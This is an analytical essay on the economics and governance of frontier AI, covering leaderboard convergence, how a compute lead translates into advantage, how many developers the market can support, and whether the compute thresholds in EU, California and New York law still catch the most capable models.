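LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, has no maximum score. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just a few companies releasing more models. (A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.) Developers also improved most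 where they were furthest behind. A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

That is the best evidence of convergence so far, but it doesn't control for compute. Followers may have caught up by spending more, which is the opposite of what the follower in Meek Models does. Voters may also have trouble telling two good answers apart.

A follower with a fixed budget needs almost two years to make the progress that the leader makes in one, so it falls further behind in time even while its scores converge with the leader's. After ten years it has reached the point where the leader was after five. Epoch AI instead finds a roughly constant lag for companies with less compute, and guesses that this is because their share of compute hasn't changed much. But these companies are raising their budgets nearly as fast as the leaders, so their success is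 weak evidence on whether a developer with a small, fixed budget could keep up.

Loss isn't enough to answer the question either. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their model covers reinforcement learning or training on AI-written data, since an AI trained in those ways no longer just imitates a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning can make models with nearly equal losses differ greatly in capability, as GPT-4o and o3 show.

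### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* treats a measure of performance as a function P(C) that never falls as effective compute C rises. The leader's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor, a, with both greater than 1. The measure is "meek" if

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

for every choice of a, b and starting compute C₀. Otherwise it is "mighty", and the leader keeps an advantage.

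Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek, because the leader gets near the limit first and the follower eventually does too. A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a technical condition that rules out erratic growth. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP raises log log C only from 4.01 to 4.09 (with natural logarithms), so most unbounded measures of practical interest are mighty.

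A bounded and an unbounded measure often describe the same ability. Suppose the leader and the follower have the two models from the earlier example, which succeed at 99% and 98% of steps and manage chains of 69 and 34 steps. If both models' error rates fall tenfold, the difference in accuracy shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, but the chains lengthen to 693 and 346 steps, so the difference in length grows from 35 steps to 347.

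The paper applies the same idea to METR's time horizon. It starts both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023, doubles the leader's horizon every seven months, and has the follower move along the same curve at 55% of the speed. Its settings give these figures:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
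| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 30% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts, and a horizon of 14,000 hours (about seven years of full-time work) is a good reason to treat them that way. The table still illustrates how the leader's advantage depends on the measure. On one-hour tasks, it rises from 21 percentage points to 27 and then falls to less than three, while on length of task it keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier abilities to be concentrated in some fields and widespread in others.

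Worse returns to scale would weaken a lead even on a measure with no upper limit. In the simple model of a chain of steps, the length of chain a system can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, so the earlier ratios also apply here. A leader with a thousand times as much compute as a rival can complete chains 2.9 times as long if α = 0.155, but only 1.4 times as long if α = 0.05. This advantage is permanent but small relative to the cost of the extra compute.

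### A use where good enough suffices

A better model has little advantage on many jobs. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel describes a programmer who asked Claude Fable to fix a simple interface bug. The model built a whole system for running the app and taking screenshots, but the fix changed only two lines of code.

Suppose a company gives AI one-hour coding jobs like this, and a person checks each result. A failed job wastes $20 of that person's time. With the success rates in the table, the leader's model fails 26.5 percentage points less often than the follower's in year 5, which saves the company $5.30 a job. In year 10 it saves only about 50 cents a job, even though the leader's training budget is by then tens of thousands of times larger than the follower's. If the leader charges over 50 cents a job more than the follower at that point, the company should switch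 to the follower.

The result depends on each failure costing little. In year 10 the follower's model still fails nearly 100 times as often as the leader's. If each failure cost $100,000, the leader's model would be worth about $2,600 more per job, and the customer would care about each further cut in the error rate.

Average scores can also hide failures that matter. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long one. Two models with equal average scores may have their long spans, or weak areas, in different places, so customers need to test a cheaper model on their own work before treating it as a substitute.

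### A contest where being ahead matters

A cheap phone can already run a chess program that beats a human champion, but extra strength still wins games against other programs. In several board games, researchers have found that playing strength rises as a power of training compute. If strength were simply proportional to compute, a program with twice its opponent's compute would win two-thirds of games, and one with ten times as much would win ten out of eleven. These odds would hold however strong both programs became, until they approached perfect play.

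Cyber attack and defence may work similarly. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that security increasingly depends on spending more tokens than the attacker. Willison (2026) explains that this argument rests on the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Mythos Preview got better results the more tokens it used.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and a defender searches it and repairs every flaw found before anyone attacks. The defender's model finds 990 of them, and the attacker's slightly better model finds the same 990 plus five more. The models would score 99% and 99.5% on a test of the share of flaws found, which is nearly a tie, but the attacker has five unrepaired flaws to exploit. If they swapped models, the attacker would have none.

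This result assumes that the better model finds everything the weaker one does. If finding a flaw is partly luck, a defender with the better model misses five flaws on average, and an attacker with the weaker model finds nearly all of those. But a second independent search by the defender would leave only 0.025 flaws on average. The number of searches then matters more than having a slightly better model, and the advantage goes to whoever can spend more on inference. The real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases.

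Defenders can also lose an early advantage. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker relative to the defender. Even if it helps the defender more at first, the balance can shift toward the attacker as the defender invests, because the attacker then has more to gain from undermining the defender's AI tools.

Followers catch up quickly when the target is fixed. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts in April 2026. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts, and an open-weight model had done so once in ten. Anthropic had first given Mythos Preview only to makers of critical software so that they could repair their systems. Their head start over the public on this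 test lasted about three months at most, and its value depended on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

High prices could leave defenders with weaker models than their attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country's adversaries could attack with frontier models while its own defenders are cut off from equivalent ones, with price as one possible reason. If a hospital can afford only last year's model, that model may be good enough for its paperwork but too weak to protect its network.

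### How much power a compute lead would give

If the abilities that matter are bounded, a compute lead mostly gives its holders extra time. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few large organisations can study powerful models and develop safeguards before everyone has them. Lynch, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that many people would have access to very strong models in the not-too-distant future. The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities with a threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do that reliably, a better frontier model doesn't take the ability away. Compute restrictions would delay such abilities but not prevent them, and safety might then depend on the least careful of many developers.

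If ever-better performance or being ahead of rivals matters more, the lead gives the biggest spenders lasting power. They could decide who gets the best models and on what terms, and could keep much of the profit. Regulators would have fewer organisations to watch, but each would be better able to resist them.

More benchmark results won't decide between these views, because both predict the same scores. They differ over which scores correspond to something people value. Prices would be better evidence. If customers stop paying extra for the newest model for a given kind of work, cheaper models are good enough for that work. If customers keep paying extra even after cheaper models pass the usual tests, they are paying for something the tests don't measure.

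To study contests between attackers and defenders, researchers could give the two sides models of different ages and different token budgets, and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the side with the newer model kept winning by the same margin as both sides improved, a compute lead would stay valuable indefinitely. If the margin shrank, or a larger token budget made up for an older model, a lead in training would matter less than money to spend on inference.

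## How many companies could afford to stay at the frontier?

A company can stay at the frontier as long as its customers pay enough to cover the cost of each new model, or someone else covers the loss. If frontier costs rise faster than the market for AI, fewer companies will be able to stay. But companies also choose how much to spend, and economic theory suggests that steep costs could sometimes allow more companies to compete at the frontier.

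### The break-even number

Training is a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on how many questions the model answers. It is also a sunk cost because the company can't get the money back if the model fails. An office building is a fixed cost but mostly not a sunk one, since the company can sell it. Inference is a variable cost because it grows with every answer.

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier AI, and half of that goes to inference and other running costs, leaving $100 billion a year for development. If staying at the frontier costs each company $20 billion a year, five companies can split the market equally and break even. If it costs $60 billion, only one company can cover its costs, and it would make a profit of $40 billion. Two companies splitting the market would have $50 billion each for development, so each would lose $10 billion.

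OpenAI already spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In a scenario from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the cost of one frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or to $38 billion if a shortage of memory chips keeps compute expensive. In that scenario, training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, half the recent rate.

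The example is generous in one respect, because it keeps the margin at 50% however many companies there are. More competitors usually means lower prices. In a standard model, where companies choose how much to sell and the price adjusts, N equal companies each keep a margin of 1/N. The number that can cover their sunk costs is then

N = √(S/F)

where S is total spending by customers and F is the sunk cost per company. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, use this formula as their starting point. At $20 billion each, the $200 billion market now supports three companies instead of five, because five would have margins of 20% and only $8 billion each for development. Doubling the number of companies takes a market four times as large.

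If companies sell identical products and compete only on price, the price falls to the running cost and no company recovers its sunk costs, so only one can survive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the AI market was close to this extreme, because the leading developers' prices reportedly barely covered their running costs.

### When companies choose how much to spend

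So far this section has treated the cost of staying at the frontier as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton distinguishes given sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, from "endogenous" ones, such as research and advertising, which companies choose in order to win customers. A bigger market has room for more companies when sunk costs are given, but when companies choose how much to spend, it also makes outspending rivals more profitable. Rivals then have to match the spending or leave, so the extra revenue pays for larger research budgets instead of supporting more companies.

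Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the mathematics. Customers buy whichever product has the highest ratio of quality to price, and reaching quality u takes research spending of

R(u) = (a/γ)(u^γ − 1)

The constant a is the unit cost of research, and γ measures how quickly its returns diminish. At high quality, doubling quality multiplies research spending by 2^γ, which is 4 if γ = 2 and about 1,000 if γ = 10. In a very large market, the number of companies settles at the value of N that solves

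N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

Market size no longer appears in the formula for N. If γ = 2, N is 2.6, so there is room for two companies whether customers spend $200 billion or $2 trillion. Each company spends 1/N of its revenue on development, here 38%, so if the market were ten times as large, development budgets would be too.

If γ = 10, the number of companies, N, rises to 6.9, and each spends only 15% of its revenue on development. Outspending a rival adds too little quality to be worthwhile, so more companies survive. Steeper costs therefore increase the number of companies in this model but reduce it in the break-even example.

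The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how companies respond. Sutton's companies stop raising their budgets when doing so is no longer profitable. The companies in the break-even example have to take the next step whatever it costs, because customers would abandon them if they fell behind. The value of γ depends on customers as well as technology, since it measures the cost of making a product worth twice as much to them. If a small gain in capability decides who wins a contest, as it may in cyber attack and defence, γ can stay low even when that gain takes an enormous amount of compute.

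AI companies have so far behaved more like the ones in the break-even example. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was almost one and a half times its $13 billion revenue. Sutton's formula doesn't allow research spending above 100% of revenue for any value of N, so OpenAI must be spending because it expects a much larger market or a prize that the model leaves out. If investors stopped expecting this, Sutton's version would become the better guide.

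Data from other industries support the basic theory. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) confirmed most of its predictions, including that minimum concentration is higher where companies choose their sunk costs. In British manufacturing, Symeonidis found that larger markets were less concentrated, except in industries with heavy advertising or research. Concentration isn't always bad for customers. In a simulation by Ford and Stern, quality relative to price kept rising after the number of companies began to fall.

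### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more, as with local water pipes. At $60 billion a year per company, two frontier developers would spend $120 billion a year to build similar models, twice what one would spend.

Korinek and Vipra argue that AI has some of the same features. Training is a large fixed cost, adapting a model to a particular use is a smaller one, and each answer is cheap to produce. The same model can also check code, edit text and give health advice, so one training run serves many industries. As the required investment grows, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the investment or the market would grow faster.

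*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) found a strong tendency towards concentration at a time when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and suggested that its producer and similar companies might need to be regulated like public utilities. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and the revised paper described the competition as fierce. The market could still become concentrated, because the early internet platforms also competed fiercely and at a loss for years before most of them disappeared.

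AI could also produce a monopoly in a way that water pipes can't, because a developer with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. If the lead grew with each round, rivals could drop out even with enough money to continue. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company makes this loop the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

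Followers can match older models ever more cheaply, which is one reply to the natural-monopoly argument. This keeps the wider AI market competitive, but it doesn't add companies at the frontier and could remove some. *Memory Scarcity* describes a "luxury-car structure", in which frontier developers have to recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the best models. If cheaper models took 60% of the $200 billion market in the example, $40 billion would remain for frontier development. That would support two companies if each had to spend $20 billion, but none if each had to spend $60 billion.

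Customers who switch easily also make it harder for one company to keep the market to itself. An AI model has weaker network effects than a social network, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. But easy switching forces prices down, and Symeonidis found that tougher price competition leads to more concentration, because fewer companies can recover their sunk costs. Easy switching could therefore still leave only one or two companies in the market, even though it would make a monopoly easier to challenge.

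Funding from cloud companies is a better reason to expect several survivors. Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic. These backers have profits from other businesses, and they get some of the money back when the developer rents their computers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. A cloud company might therefore support a developer that an ordinary investor would abandon. But those developers would be less independent, and only a few cloud companies are that large.

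Governments might also pay to keep a national developer going to avoid depending on a foreign monopolist. In that case, the number of frontier developers would depend partly on how many states could afford to support one.

### What the accounts of 2026 suggest

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the figures from Anthropic's updated filing. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays reports by Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*.

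| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Growth since a year earlier | about 12-fold | about 2.6-fold |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

At this rate the two companies would take in $108 billion a year. With the 50% margin from the example, they would have $54 billion for development, enough for two companies to spend $20 billion each. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Google and every other developer, and because the two companies count revenue differently. 金融界 points out that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels.

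The two companies' combined revenue rose about fivefold in a year, while the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so the number of companies the market can support should have been rising. In the steep cases described at the start, frontier cost grows five- or sevenfold per step. With one step a year, revenue would have to keep growing at least at its 2026 pace to support the same number of companies. If revenue only doubled each year while development costs grew fivefold, a market that supported five companies would support two a year later and none the year after.

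Investors can postpone that outcome. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, which would cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for almost three years. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its third-quarter operating loss was small and followed an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

Anthropic's contracts are a bigger risk than its losses. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on short-term compute, which costs it much more than compute under long contracts. Long contracts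 make each model cheaper and favour companies big enough to sign them. But they also commit a company to spending on models it hasn't designed, for customers it doesn't have yet. If returns to scale worsened, Anthropic couldn't simply cut its budget as the companies in Sutton's model do.

Companies are already competing on price, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has had trouble predicting its sales. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

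Some companies have already stopped trying to stay at the frontier. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think that rising investment requirements played an important part in all three. These deals had much the same effect as mergers but were not legally mergers, so competition authorities can easily miss them.

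A newcomer with enough money could still enter the field. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on a leading ranking within 17 months of its founding in 2023. But even this very well-funded newcomer became part of a larger business, as Musk merged it with his social network X in 2025 and with his rocket company SpaceX in 2026.

### Chips, drugs and particle physics

Leading-edge chipmaking is the closest match for the break-even example. In the early 2000s, more than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost roughly $2–3 billion each. By the early 2020s, a leading-edge factory cost about $20 billion, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still competed to build one, even though the market had grown enormously. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to leave, cancelled its next generation of chips in 2018 and kept making older kinds profitably enough to survive.

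Companies can still sell advanced chips even though fewer companies manufacture them. Nvidia and Apple design their own and pay TSMC to make them. Similarly, an AI industry with two frontier developers could have thousands of companies building products on their models, as long as both developers kept selling access on reasonable terms.

Chipmaking also shows how states react when few companies remain. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for making the most advanced chips. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for its chip industry under a 2022 law, and the European Union planned to mobilise €43 billion for its own. In 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel after the company got into difficulty.

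The cost of drug discovery rose steeply without the same collapse in the number of companies. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put the cost of an approved drug at $2.6 billion, two and a half times their estimate for the previous generation of drugs. That figure includes spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, and other researchers' estimates are much lower. Bernard Munos counted 261 organisations that had won US approval for at least one new drug between 1950 and 2008. Mergers had absorbed 137 of them, but 105 still existed.

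A more general version of Sutton's theory explains the difference. As Sheldon describes it, heavy research spending leads to concentration when success on one line of research takes customers from products based on the others. A better cancer drug doesn't take customers from a company that makes insulin, so outspending the whole industry would be pointless. By contrast, a single advance in manufacturing can benefit most leading-edge chips.

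The genetically modified crop industry shifted from many small start-ups to a few large companies. In the 1990s, new products required companies to combine several kinds of patented knowledge, and larger companies bought the start-ups to get it. From 1998, six companies ran more than 80% of US trials of these crops.

The market for general-purpose AI looks more like the market for chips than the market for drugs, because one model serves many uses and a better one can win customers in all of them. That could change if customers came to prefer separate models for fields such as medicine, robotics or law, and the training data for one field didn't help in the others. Anthropic's strength in coding tools and OpenAI's in consumer products are a small step in that direction, but both companies still train general models.

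Particle physics had no customers to pay for its machines, so states shared the cost. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and it had 25 member states by 2025. Members contribute according to their national income. The United States tried to build a larger collider on its own, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to around $11 billion. The United States later helped pay for CERN's Large Hadron Collider instead.

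CERN's founding agreement rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Its members have little to lose by sharing knowledge of the Higgs boson. Frontier AI has commercial and military value as soon as it works, and publishing everything could spread dangerous abilities, so members of a similar AI project would have to agree on who could use the model and for what. Frontier AI is also more expensive than CERN, whose yearly budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs is less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

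### Fewer companies to supervise

With two or three frontier developers, a regulator could place staff in each one and follow every large training run. An agreement to slow down or share safety tests would also be easier to keep. Suppose N companies share the benefits of an agreement equally, and a company that breaks it gets everyone's benefits for one year, after which the agreement collapses. Each company then has a financial reason to keep the agreement only if it values next year's money at 1 − 1/N or more of this year's. That threshold is 50% for two companies and 80% for five, so an agreement among fewer companies can hold even if they are less patient.

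The calculation assumes that cheating benefits a company for only a year. If a company could use that year to start an intelligence feedback loop and gain a permanent lead, even two companies might not trust each other. Each would need ways to verify what the other was training.

Companies can also be unwilling to act first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company in its prospectus, but says the whole industry must adopt other measures to pace frontier development together. That condition is easier to meet when the industry has fewer companies, at least until followers reach the same abilities at lower cost and have to be included.

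Concentration also weakens the regulator. If one of five companies says that a safety test is impossible, the regulator can ask the other four. If there is only one company, the regulator has to take its word or develop the expertise itself. A sole supplier can also threaten to withhold its best model from a country, and a government that depends on the model for defence or public services may be unwilling to risk losing it. Korinek and Vipra warn that, with sufficiently advanced AI, market concentration could turn into political and social power on an unprecedented scale.

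Regulation can also reduce the number of companies. Sheldon notes that costly approval procedures for modified crops add to sunk costs and keep some developers out permanently. In the break-even example, five companies had just enough to pay $20 billion each. A licensing system that cost each of them another $1 billion would leave room for only four. The safety benefits might justify losing one company, but the biggest companies would have a commercial reason to support expensive rules.

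Safety spending could rise or fall. A company that barely breaks even has to cut something else to pay for more testing, and it may release a model early to stay in business. The single company in the $60 billion example has $40 billion of profit and no rival close behind. It could afford much better safeguards, but it wouldn't lose business to competitors if it neglected them.

Failures would do more damage in a concentrated market. If one of two suppliers closed, hospitals, banks and government offices might all have to move to the other at once, and it might not have enough chips to serve them. A security flaw in one model would expose a large part of the economy. The harm could also spread to suppliers, since the companies building Anthropic's data centres, for example, are counting on the money it has committed to pay them. A government might feel it had to rescue a failing developer,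 as the United States supported Intel, and a developer that expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

A failing company also has assets that a regulator can't treat as ordinary, including the parameters of its best model. Someone has to keep the parameters secure while creditors argue over what the company owes them. Bank supervisors require large banks to plan for an orderly closure. Frontier developers could prepare similar plans, naming who would hold the model and who would keep essential services running.

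### What competition law can and can't do

If only one developer can cover its costs, competition authorities can't keep a second at the frontier by blocking a merger. Merger control is more useful when costs are lower and several companies could survive. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's secrets before a court reverses the deal. They also suggest examining exclusive cloud contracts and other arrangements that give a large company control without a formal purchase.

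Some of Korinek and Vipra's other proposals would make it cheaper to compete. Common technical standards would help customers switch, and compulsory sharing of data or research results would help lagging companies catch up. Korinek and Vipra recognise that sharing research and encouraging open models carry safety risks. A competition authority could easily order a developer to share the same research that a safety regulator had ordered it to withhold.

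When a monopoly is unavoidable, the terms of access matter more than the number of companies. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that controls the computing infrastructure, sells access to it and also runs an application that competes with its customers'. Each application's quality is a weighted average of the service it receives and its developer's own effort. If service has a weight of 80%, a rival that loses one point of service quality must add four points of effort to compensate. In the case the paper analyses, the infrastructure company does best when its own application gets service at least as good as any rival's. A rule against discrimination, like those for electricity networks, would aim to stop the company from using slow or unreliable service to push rivals out.

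Utility regulators often cap prices as well. In the $60 billion example, running costs are $100 billion and development costs $60 billion, so a regulator could cut prices by 20% and the company would still break even at the same volume of sales. But the regulator would have to decide how much frontier development customers should pay for. If the company could recover whatever it spent, it would have little reason to economise, and if it could recover too little, frontier progress would slow. Some people would welcome a public decision on the pace of AI, but a price regulator would be an odd body to make it.

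Competition law can also obstruct safety agreements. If the leading developers privately agreed to delay a more powerful model, their customers would have less choice, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. EU law allows some agreements between competitors if consumers share the benefits, but the companies would have to judge for themselves whether theirs qualified. A government could avoid the problem by requiring the delay by law, or by exempting agreements on safety measures but not agreements to set prices or divide customers.

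### Public and pooled development

The European Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Xinhua reported. That is a little over €4 billion per centre on average. Over the next 12 months, Anthropic alone has to pay more than twice the whole programme's cost under its existing contracts.

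To become a frontier developer, a computing centre would also need researchers, data and someone with the authority to decide which model gets most of the chips. If seven centres divide their computing time among hundreds of universities and companies, Europe could gain many useful models but none at the frontier. A single frontier run might require all the centres to work together and their host governments to accept delays to their own projects.

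Steep costs would make that choice harder to avoid. In the earlier example, where each step takes 30 times the compute of the last, a frontier run would cost $28 billion after two steps. Europe's €30 billion would cover about one such run, but less than a fifth of a run after three steps. Matching the original model would cost only $7.8 million by then, so the same money would pay for many more runs just behind the frontier.

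For public services, research and most businesses, a good model a few years behind the frontier may be enough, and a public programme could provide one without competing at the frontier. The main exception is defence against cyber attacks that use frontier models. Governments that want a frontier model for this could pool their money, as they did for CERN, or negotiate guaranteed access with a private developer. Pooling would give them control over the model's safety and release, but only if they could agree on both. A contract would be cheaper and quicker, but it would depend on the developer honouring it and the developer's home government allowing it to.

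## Would laws triggered by training compute still catch the most capable models?

Few governments will own a frontier model, so they influence frontier AI mostly through laws that bind private developers. The European Union, California and New York each have such a law, and which models each law covers depends on training compute. This works as long as the most capable models also took the most compute to train. If frontier gains became steeply more expensive, that would remain true only if algorithmic progress also slowed.

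### What the three laws count

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who is bound | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Developers of such models, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
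| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who can change the figure | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The state legislature | The state legislature |

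The EU threshold is only a presumption. A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on evidence such as its test results or its number of business users. In the two American laws, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with less is outside the law however capable it is.

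Most of the duties California imposes apply to individual models. A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold must publish a safety report on that model, but it doesn't have to publish one on a model below the threshold, even if that model turns out to be just as dangerous.

The laws also count different kinds of compute. California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU Act's explanatory text adds the compute used to make synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate its training text, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 by the European method but probably only 8 × 10^25 by the Californian one, which would leave the model outside SB 53. Neither law counts the compute customers use to run the model.

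California's figure could have been easier to change. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a clause in the July 2025 draft that let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The final law omits that power and instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature decides whether to make them. According to a later analysis for the Assembly, the bill's opponents also secured a higher revenue cut-off and the removal of independent audits.

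California's legislators knew that the compute threshold might not last. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and could need further legislation.

That legislation may come soon. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. It also describes two federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, that members of Congress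 were still preparing or revising. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) lists Illinois among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. But in early December 2026, the training compute thresholds in California and New York were both still 10^26 operations.

### The case for a first filter

Regulators can't test every model in depth, so they need an easy way to choose which ones to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best single measure for this. It tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can check it to some extent from a company's chips or cloud bills. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small companies.

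Heim and Koessler would use compute to find the models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of what those models can do, rather than compute, to decide what safeguards they need. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats a threshold as a starting point for scrutiny and warns against relying on it alone.

Few models have exceeded the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30, out of many hundreds released. A regulator could examine 30 models, and dismissing the harmless ones would require some paperwork from each developer.

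The opposite mistake, letting a dangerous model fall below the compute threshold, is more serious. Nobody has to test that model or report on it, so officials may not find out that the threshold missed it until something goes wrong. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly remedies this, but someone first has to notice the model. California and New York have no second filter to catch a model that the threshold misses.

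### Two kinds of drift

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves. More efficient training lets developers build dangerous models without reaching the threshold, while cheaper compute makes it easier for ordinary models to exceed it.

Suppose training a model with a given capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithms become *a* times more efficient each year, reaching the same capability will take 10^26 / *a*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The table shows the results for fast progress (*a* = 3) and slow progress (*a* = 1.5).

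The last column shows the cost of the compute, assuming a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The costs also assume that compute per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, 3-fold progress | FLOP needed, 1.5-fold progress | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
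| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | $99 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | $71 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $26 million |

After two years of fast algorithmic progress, a developer could reproduce the capability with barely more compute than the European threshold, while after two years of slow progress it would still need more than four times that threshold. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.9-fold a year, in Patel and Han's tests on public data, to 3–4-fold. At 1.9-fold, the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in about three and a half years.

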